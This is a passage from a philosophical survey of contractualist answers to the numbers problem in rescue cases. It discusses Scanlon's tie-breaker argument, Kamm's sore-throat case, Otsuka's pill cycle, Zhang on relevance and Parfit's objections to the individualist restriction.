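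But the comparison with the father is imperfect. He already cares about his wife and daughter, and his reasons to go home are his own in an ordinary sense. B's and C's wishes to live become reasons for A only because contractualism requires A to look for principles that others can accept. Taurek could agree that A must consider both B and C but deny that two such reasons are harder to resist than one. Scanlon admits he has no general explanation of how several people's reasons can add up to make one person's reason insufficient. In these cases he relies on the idea he and Kamm began with, that equal reasons counterbalance each other.

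The asymmetry also doesn't change whom the rescuer must save when everyone stands to lose the same. X, Y and Z may not add weight to W's side of the scale, but they may remove an equal weight from the other side, which tips the scale just as far. The asymmetry could matter when the harms are unequal, because people facing lesser harms cannot pool their reasons to reject a principle. It also preserves the contractualist explanation of the duty. W objects to dying, not to the total number of deaths, and the other people's reasons affect only whether that objection is sufficient.

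This is a good answer to Otsuka if the Individualist Restriction limits only the grounds on which a person may reject a principle, as Scanlon thinks it does. But someone who accepted the restriction because nobody suffers more than one death will probably feel that on this reading it loses what made it appealing.

Under the revised argument, B can also object to the weighted lottery. Compared with the lottery, a rule that requires saving B and C lowers A's chance of survival from one third to zero and raises B's and C's from two thirds to one. If B rejects the lottery, C's gain counterbalances A's loss, and B's own gain is unopposed. The same reasoning applies to a coin toss, where each person's chance changes by one half. Timmermann would object to using C's gain to counterbalance A's loss, since he denies that other people's claims can balance A's claim to a chance.

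Scanlon can now answer Anscombe's question about who is wronged. A rescuer who saves the smaller group wrongs every member of the larger one, because each could reject any principle that permitted it. Zhang objected that each person's complaint is no stronger when a billion people are in danger than when two are. Scanlon accepts this, since he finds it implausible that the presence of other people on the same rock could strengthen one person's objection to being left there. Kamm observed that abandoning a larger group is a greater wrong. Following Kumar, Scanlon explains this by saying that the rescuer wrongs more people.

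Zhang thinks each person's complaint does become stronger, and gives his own argument for why. A rescuer who saves A treats A's life as important enough to justify letting two people die. B's life is equally important, and saving B would mean letting only one person die. Equal consideration therefore requires the rescuer to recognize a stronger reason to save B. A rescuer who saves A anyway undervalues B's life compared with A's, and B can complain about this as an individual. If B were one of a million, saving A would undervalue B's life even more. A lottery would not answer the complaint, because B is not asking to make a difference.

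Zhang uses the total value of the lives at stake only to explain B's personal complaint, so he too can claim to respect the restriction. His argument will not persuade Taurek, who denies that two deaths are a greater loss than one. Scanlon accepts that two deaths are worse, but to accept Zhang's argument he would have to give up his view that C's presence does not strengthen B's objection.

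## Unequal harms, and Parfit's case against the individualist restriction

So far, C has stood to lose as much as A or B. Suppose C has only a sore throat, and the rescuer can either save A's life, or save B's life and cure C. Kamm, who devised this case, thinks it would be wrong to choose which of two people lives on the basis of a sore throat, and that the rescuer should toss a coin, as if C were healthy.

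The tie-breaker argument seems to imply the opposite. A's claim balances B's and nothing balances C's, so C's sore throat should settle who dies. The slightest extra weight would tip a real scale, but balancing is only an image here, as Doggett says, so Kamm and Scanlon can deny that every leftover claim breaks a tie. They then have to say how serious a claim must be to break one. The sore throat is an easy case, but it is much less obvious that the rescuer should ignore C if C would lose a finger.

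### What may break a tie

One possible limit is that a claim can break a tie between two deaths only if enough claims of the same kind could together balance a death. This limit excludes sore throats, but it may also exclude some claims that should be able to break ties. Kamm holds that a rescuer should save one life rather than prevent any number of people from losing the use of one leg. Yet she thinks that preventing one person from losing the use of a leg could decide which of two people to save.

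Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, propose a limit that allows for this. They assume that fairness requires a random choice between equal claims. Since B's claim is as strong as A's, A is entitled to a 50 percent chance of living, though not to be saved outright, and loses that chance if C's claim breaks the tie. C's claim can therefore break the tie only if claims of that kind could weigh against a 50 percent chance of life. The loss of a leg's use might, but no number of sore throats could. If C will die without the medicine, C's claim easily passes this test, so it still breaks the tie in the original example.

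Bourguignon and Mossé offer this to explain Kamm's judgment, not to prove it. Someone who thinks that enough sore throats can outweigh anything could accept the test and conclude that a sore throat may break the tie. The explanation also suits Kamm better than Scanlon, who does not require a coin toss between A and B. If A has no claim to a coin toss, a rescuer who picks B because of C's sore throat has not deprived A of anything A was owed. Scanlon would need a different explanation of why choosing for that reason is wrong.

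The test becomes harder to apply when more people are in danger. If the rescuer can save only one of *N* people, each has a fair chance of 1/*N*, which may be smaller than the chance of winning a lottery. Perhaps a sore throat could outweigh such a small chance. But if even a tiny fair chance of life keeps significant weight, deciding by the sore throat is worse than in Kamm's case, because it deprives many more people of their chance. Bourguignon and Mossé leave both answers open.

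A trivial tie-breaker can also be hard to spot. Suppose that one death balances ten severe illnesses, and that ten severe illnesses balance 1,000 mild ones, but that no number of mild illnesses can weigh against a death or even a 50 percent chance of one. A rescuer who can help either one dying person or 1,001 people with mild illnesses must then help the dying person. Now add ten severely ill people to each group. Some philosophers, including Aart van Gils and Patrick Tomlin, think the rescuer should help the larger group instead. The ten severe illnesses in that group balance the death, and 1,000 of its mild illnesses balance the ten severe illnesses in the smaller group, which leaves one mild illness to break the tie.

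Bourguignon and Mossé reply that anyone who rejects the sore throat as a tie-breaker should reject this too. In both cases a dying person loses a 50 percent chance of life for the sake of one minor complaint. Someone who wants to keep the switch would have to explain why it matters how the tie arose.

### One death against many paralyses

Most people think that a rescuer should prevent 1,000 people from becoming completely paralyzed rather than save the life of one other person, A. In pairwise comparison, A's claim to life is stronger than each person's claim to avoid paralysis, so there is no tie and the tie-breaker argument does not apply. The rescuer could create a tie only by aggregating, that is, by weighing several paralyses together against one death.

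Scanlon could accept this result and say that the rescuer must save A no matter how many others face paralysis. Otsuka notes that Scanlon, given his individualism, found such claims hard to resist. But Otsuka uses an example about pills to show that refusing to count lesser harms has a drawback.

Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer has three pills. Three of the people would each regain both arms from one pill, and more pills would not help them further. The fourth would regain one arm from a first pill, the other arm from a second and a leg from a third. The rescuer has four options:

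| Option | Group of three | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|
| (i) All three pills to the group | Each regains two limbs | Regains none |
| (ii) Two pills to the group, one to the fourth person | Two people regain two limbs each, one regains none | Regains one limb |
| (iii) One pill to the group, two to the fourth person | One person regains two limbs, two regain none | Regains two limbs |
| (iv) All three pills to the fourth person | Nobody regains any | Regains three limbs |

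Compare (i) with (ii). The rescuer is deciding whether one pill should restore two limbs to a member of the group or one limb to the fourth person. Someone who compares individual claims will prefer (i). The same reasoning favors (ii) over (iii) and (iii) over (iv). But in a choice between (i) and (iv), the fourth person stands to gain three limbs and each of the others only two. If numbers do not count, (iv) is better than (i):

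(i) > (ii) > (iii) > (iv) > (i)

Whatever the rescuer does, another option is better. Otsuka directs this argument at people who deny any duty to save the greater number. Scanlon affirms that duty when the harms are equal, but none of these comparisons involves equal harms, so his tie-breaker does not help. If he holds that the greater individual harm always takes priority, he faces the same cycle.

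A contractualist might try to avoid the cycle by comparing all four options at once and minimizing the largest individual complaint. The fourth person could complain of losing three limbs under (i), while nobody could complain of losing more than two under any other option. This rule does avoid the cycle, but it excludes (i), which restores the most limbs. It also ranks (ii) and (iv) equally, although (iv) leaves three people with nothing and (ii) leaves only one person with nothing.

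Letting numbers count removes this cycle, because three people's gains of two limbs each can then outweigh one person's gain of three. But it can produce another cycle. Otsuka imagines 26 buttons. The first spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain, and each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain. The last spares about 34 million people a very mild one. At each step it seems better to help twice as many people, yet it also seems better to press the first button than the last. Otsuka finds this cycle less damaging than the one with the pills, which takes only four large steps, because it depends on many tiny differences that people may be bad at judging.

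### Relevance

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon suggested that numbers count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Paralysis may be relevant to death, so a rescuer should consider how many people face each. But a headache is not relevant to death, so the rescuer should save one life rather than cure any number of headaches. With this addition, several relevant harms can together tie with a greater harm, and one more relevant harm can break the tie.

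Zhang objects that Scanlon does not explain what makes a harm relevant or show that the Individualist Restriction allows relevant claims to be added together. A justification for adding them would make the tie-breaker argument redundant. One death is certainly relevant to another, so the rescuer could count B's and C's claims together from the start. Scanlon could keep the tie-breaker for equal harms and justify the treatment of unequal harms separately, but it would be strange if a duty to save two people from death and a duty to save 1,000 from paralysis had nothing in common.

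Zhang tries to supply the missing account of relevance. A parent who sells a Rembrandt to a buyer who plans to destroy it, in order to support a struggling family, may have misjudged how valuable the painting is. Someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table makes the worse mistake of not understanding what kind of value it has. Steadying a table is normally worth doing, but it is no reason at all to fold up a Rembrandt. Zhang thinks that curing a headache is likewise no reason to let someone die. If curing one headache provides no reason, curing a million gives the rescuer no reasons to add up. Preventing paralysis does provide a reason, even when a life is at stake.

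Zhang's argument from equal consideration holds that a rescuer who gives up two lives for A's sake, but will not give up one for B's, undervalues B. He then extends the argument to unequal harms, where what the rescuer is willing to give up for each person should be proportional to what that person stands to lose. Suppose that avoiding paralysis is half as important as avoiding death. A rescuer who saves A and leaves *n* people to become paralyzed gives up the equivalent of *n*/2 lives for A. The rescuer should then be willing to give up half as much, or *n*/4 lives, for each of the others. Helping them would mean giving up only A's life, so each of them has a complaint once *n* is greater than four. A utilitarian, who adds up the harms, would favor them once *n* was greater than two. Taken literally, then, proportional consideration protects the person who stands to lose most better than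 utilitarianism does.

Kamm's view about the use of a leg is hard to fit into this account. If losing it counts at all when a life is at stake, enough such losses should eventually outweigh a death, which Kamm denies. If it does not count, it should not be able to break a tie. Zhang could answer that whether something is a reason depends on the circumstances, but he would then need to explain why the same loss would count between two equal claims to life but not against a claim to life that no equal claim opposes.

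### Parfit's two cases

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argued that Scanlon should give up the individualist restriction altogether. He returned to this in chapter 21 of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) and in the posthumous *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. In the posthumous paper, Parfit attacks the restriction that makes a tie-breaker necessary, but does not dispute the tie-breaker argument. He mentions Scanlon's view that numbers can break ties, and the suggestion that numbers count when one burden is not much smaller than another, but sets both aside as complications.

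Parfit imagines that Jack and several other people are 25 years old and have conditions that will shorten their lives. Their doctors must choose between two treatments:

| | No treatment | Treating Jack | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack lives to 30, the others to 70 | Everyone lives to 70 | Jack lives to 30, the others to 75 |
| Case Two | Everyone lives to 30 | Jack lives to 70, the others to 30 | Everyone lives to 35 |

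In both cases the doctors can give Jack forty more years. In Case One they could instead give five years to each of the others, and in Case Two they could instead give five years to everyone, including Jack. Jack stands to lose far more than any other individual, so the restriction favors giving him the forty years in both cases, however many others there are.

Parfit thinks this is fairly plausible in Case One unless the number of others is very large. With eight others, each treatment would add forty years in total. Even with twenty others, who would gain 100 years between them, it is reasonable to treat Jack. But Parfit thinks this is because Jack would otherwise die at 30, while the others will live to 70 anyway, and not because forty years is a larger benefit than five.

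Case Two removes this difference. Jack and the others would all die at 30, and the restriction still favors giving Jack forty years over giving five years each to him and a million other people. Parfit calls this clearly false. The enormous total is not his only reason, because he would also favor the shared treatment with just six others. The seven people would then gain a total of 35 years, which is less than Jack could gain alone, but the years would be more fairly distributed.

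A contractualist who gives more weight to the claims of those who would die youngest still has to count people at some point to get the right answer. The shared treatment already takes Jack to 35, so his claim to 35 further years competes with other people's claims to live beyond 30. If one person's five years outweighed Jack's 35, the doctors would have to choose the shared treatment even if there were only one other patient, which seems too extreme.

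Parfit concludes that Scanlon misdiagnosed what is wrong with utilitarianism. In Parfit's view, utilitarians are right to count people but wrong to think that the distribution of benefits and burdens makes no moral difference. If distribution matters, that would also explain why the viewers' pleasure should not outweigh Jones's pain in the Transmitter Room, since Jones is so much worse off than they are. Parfit admits that situations like Case Two are uncommon, because doctors can often give everyone an equal benefit and nobody could reasonably object to that. But he thinks such cases show most clearly what the restriction implies.

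Without the restriction, people could object on behalf of a group. Parfit, in *Responses*, considers a choice between giving one person twenty more years and giving a thousand others five more years each. He thinks the thousand could object that together they would lose 5,000 years. Taurek would answer that nobody loses 5,000 years. That answer is less persuasive in Case Two, where it would require the doctors to let a million people die at 30 so that Jack could live to 70 instead of 35.

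Parfit thinks that contractualism would still differ from utilitarianism without the individualist restriction, since contractualists could hold that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. But he connects the revised theory with rule consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if it violates the principles whose general acceptance would have the best results. In *Responses*, he writes that Scanlon's formula, once revised, "would then also support Rule Consequentialism." He has two revisions in mind, which would let people appeal to numbers and, in some cases, object that an outcome was impersonally worse. He does not claim there that the first revision alone would turn contractualism into rule consequentialism.

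### Scanlon's later view of relevance

In his 2025 paper, Scanlon accepts part of Parfit's criticism. He believes his new way of counting everyone's reasons is compatible with the restriction, properly understood, because each person still objects only on his or her own behalf. Parfit wanted each person to be able to speak for the group as well.

Scanlon worked out his new method only for equal harms. To extend it, he says, contractualists would need to know how many lesser harms counterbalance a greater one. In Parfit's Case Two, the benefits are all years of life, which allows a simple test. Suppose Ann, one of the other patients, wants to reject a principle that permits the doctors to treat Jack alone. If she does, Jack will lose 35 years, but each of the remaining patients will gain five. Seven such gains would counterbalance Jack's loss, leaving Ann's five years unopposed. With eight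 patients besides Jack, Ann could therefore reject the principle without objecting on anyone else's behalf.

Parfit thought that seven or fewer would be enough. Scanlon could agree by giving extra weight to the years of people who would otherwise die at 30, and he is inclined to accept that reasons can vary in strength in this way. So his method can probably give Parfit's answer in Case Two while keeping part of the restriction.

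But the same calculation could bring back the utilitarian answer in the Transmitter Room. If enough viewers' pleasure can counterbalance Jones's pain, one more viewer could reject a principle that permits the station to help Jones. Scanlon now relies on relevance to prevent this. He once thought that relevance depended only on how serious the harms are, but he now thinks it also depends on what someone is deciding and how the people involved are related.

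The television company has led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match and may have charged them for it. Scanlon compares this to a promise that someone may break to help a person in serious need. Jones's pain releases the company from its obligation to each viewer, so no such obligations remain to be added up. Routine maintenance would not release the company, so it ought to schedule maintenance for when few people are watching. The number of viewers can therefore matter for maintenance but not for rescuing Jones. Scanlon argues that if viewers who have paid for the match have no relevant claim against Jones, neither do strangers who would merely enjoy it.

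Scanlon concedes that whether a reason is relevant is "broadly speaking a moral question." He says this does not make contractualism circular as long as contractualists can answer the question by their own method. He thinks they can in the Transmitter Room case but is not sure they always can. He also admits that contractualism explains less if it has to rely on moral judgments about relevance, since he meant it to explain right and wrong in terms of people's reasons.

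His treatment of the viewers also leaves a gap. The company's obligation to each viewer, considered alone, gives way to Jones's need. But one person's claim to avoid paralysis likewise gives way to A's claim to life, and Scanlon allows that enough such claims might counterbalance a death. He must therefore distinguish claims that are merely weaker from claims that stop counting altogether. Zhang's Rembrandt example is an attempt to draw this distinction, but Scanlon says he has no general account of when a consideration is relevant.
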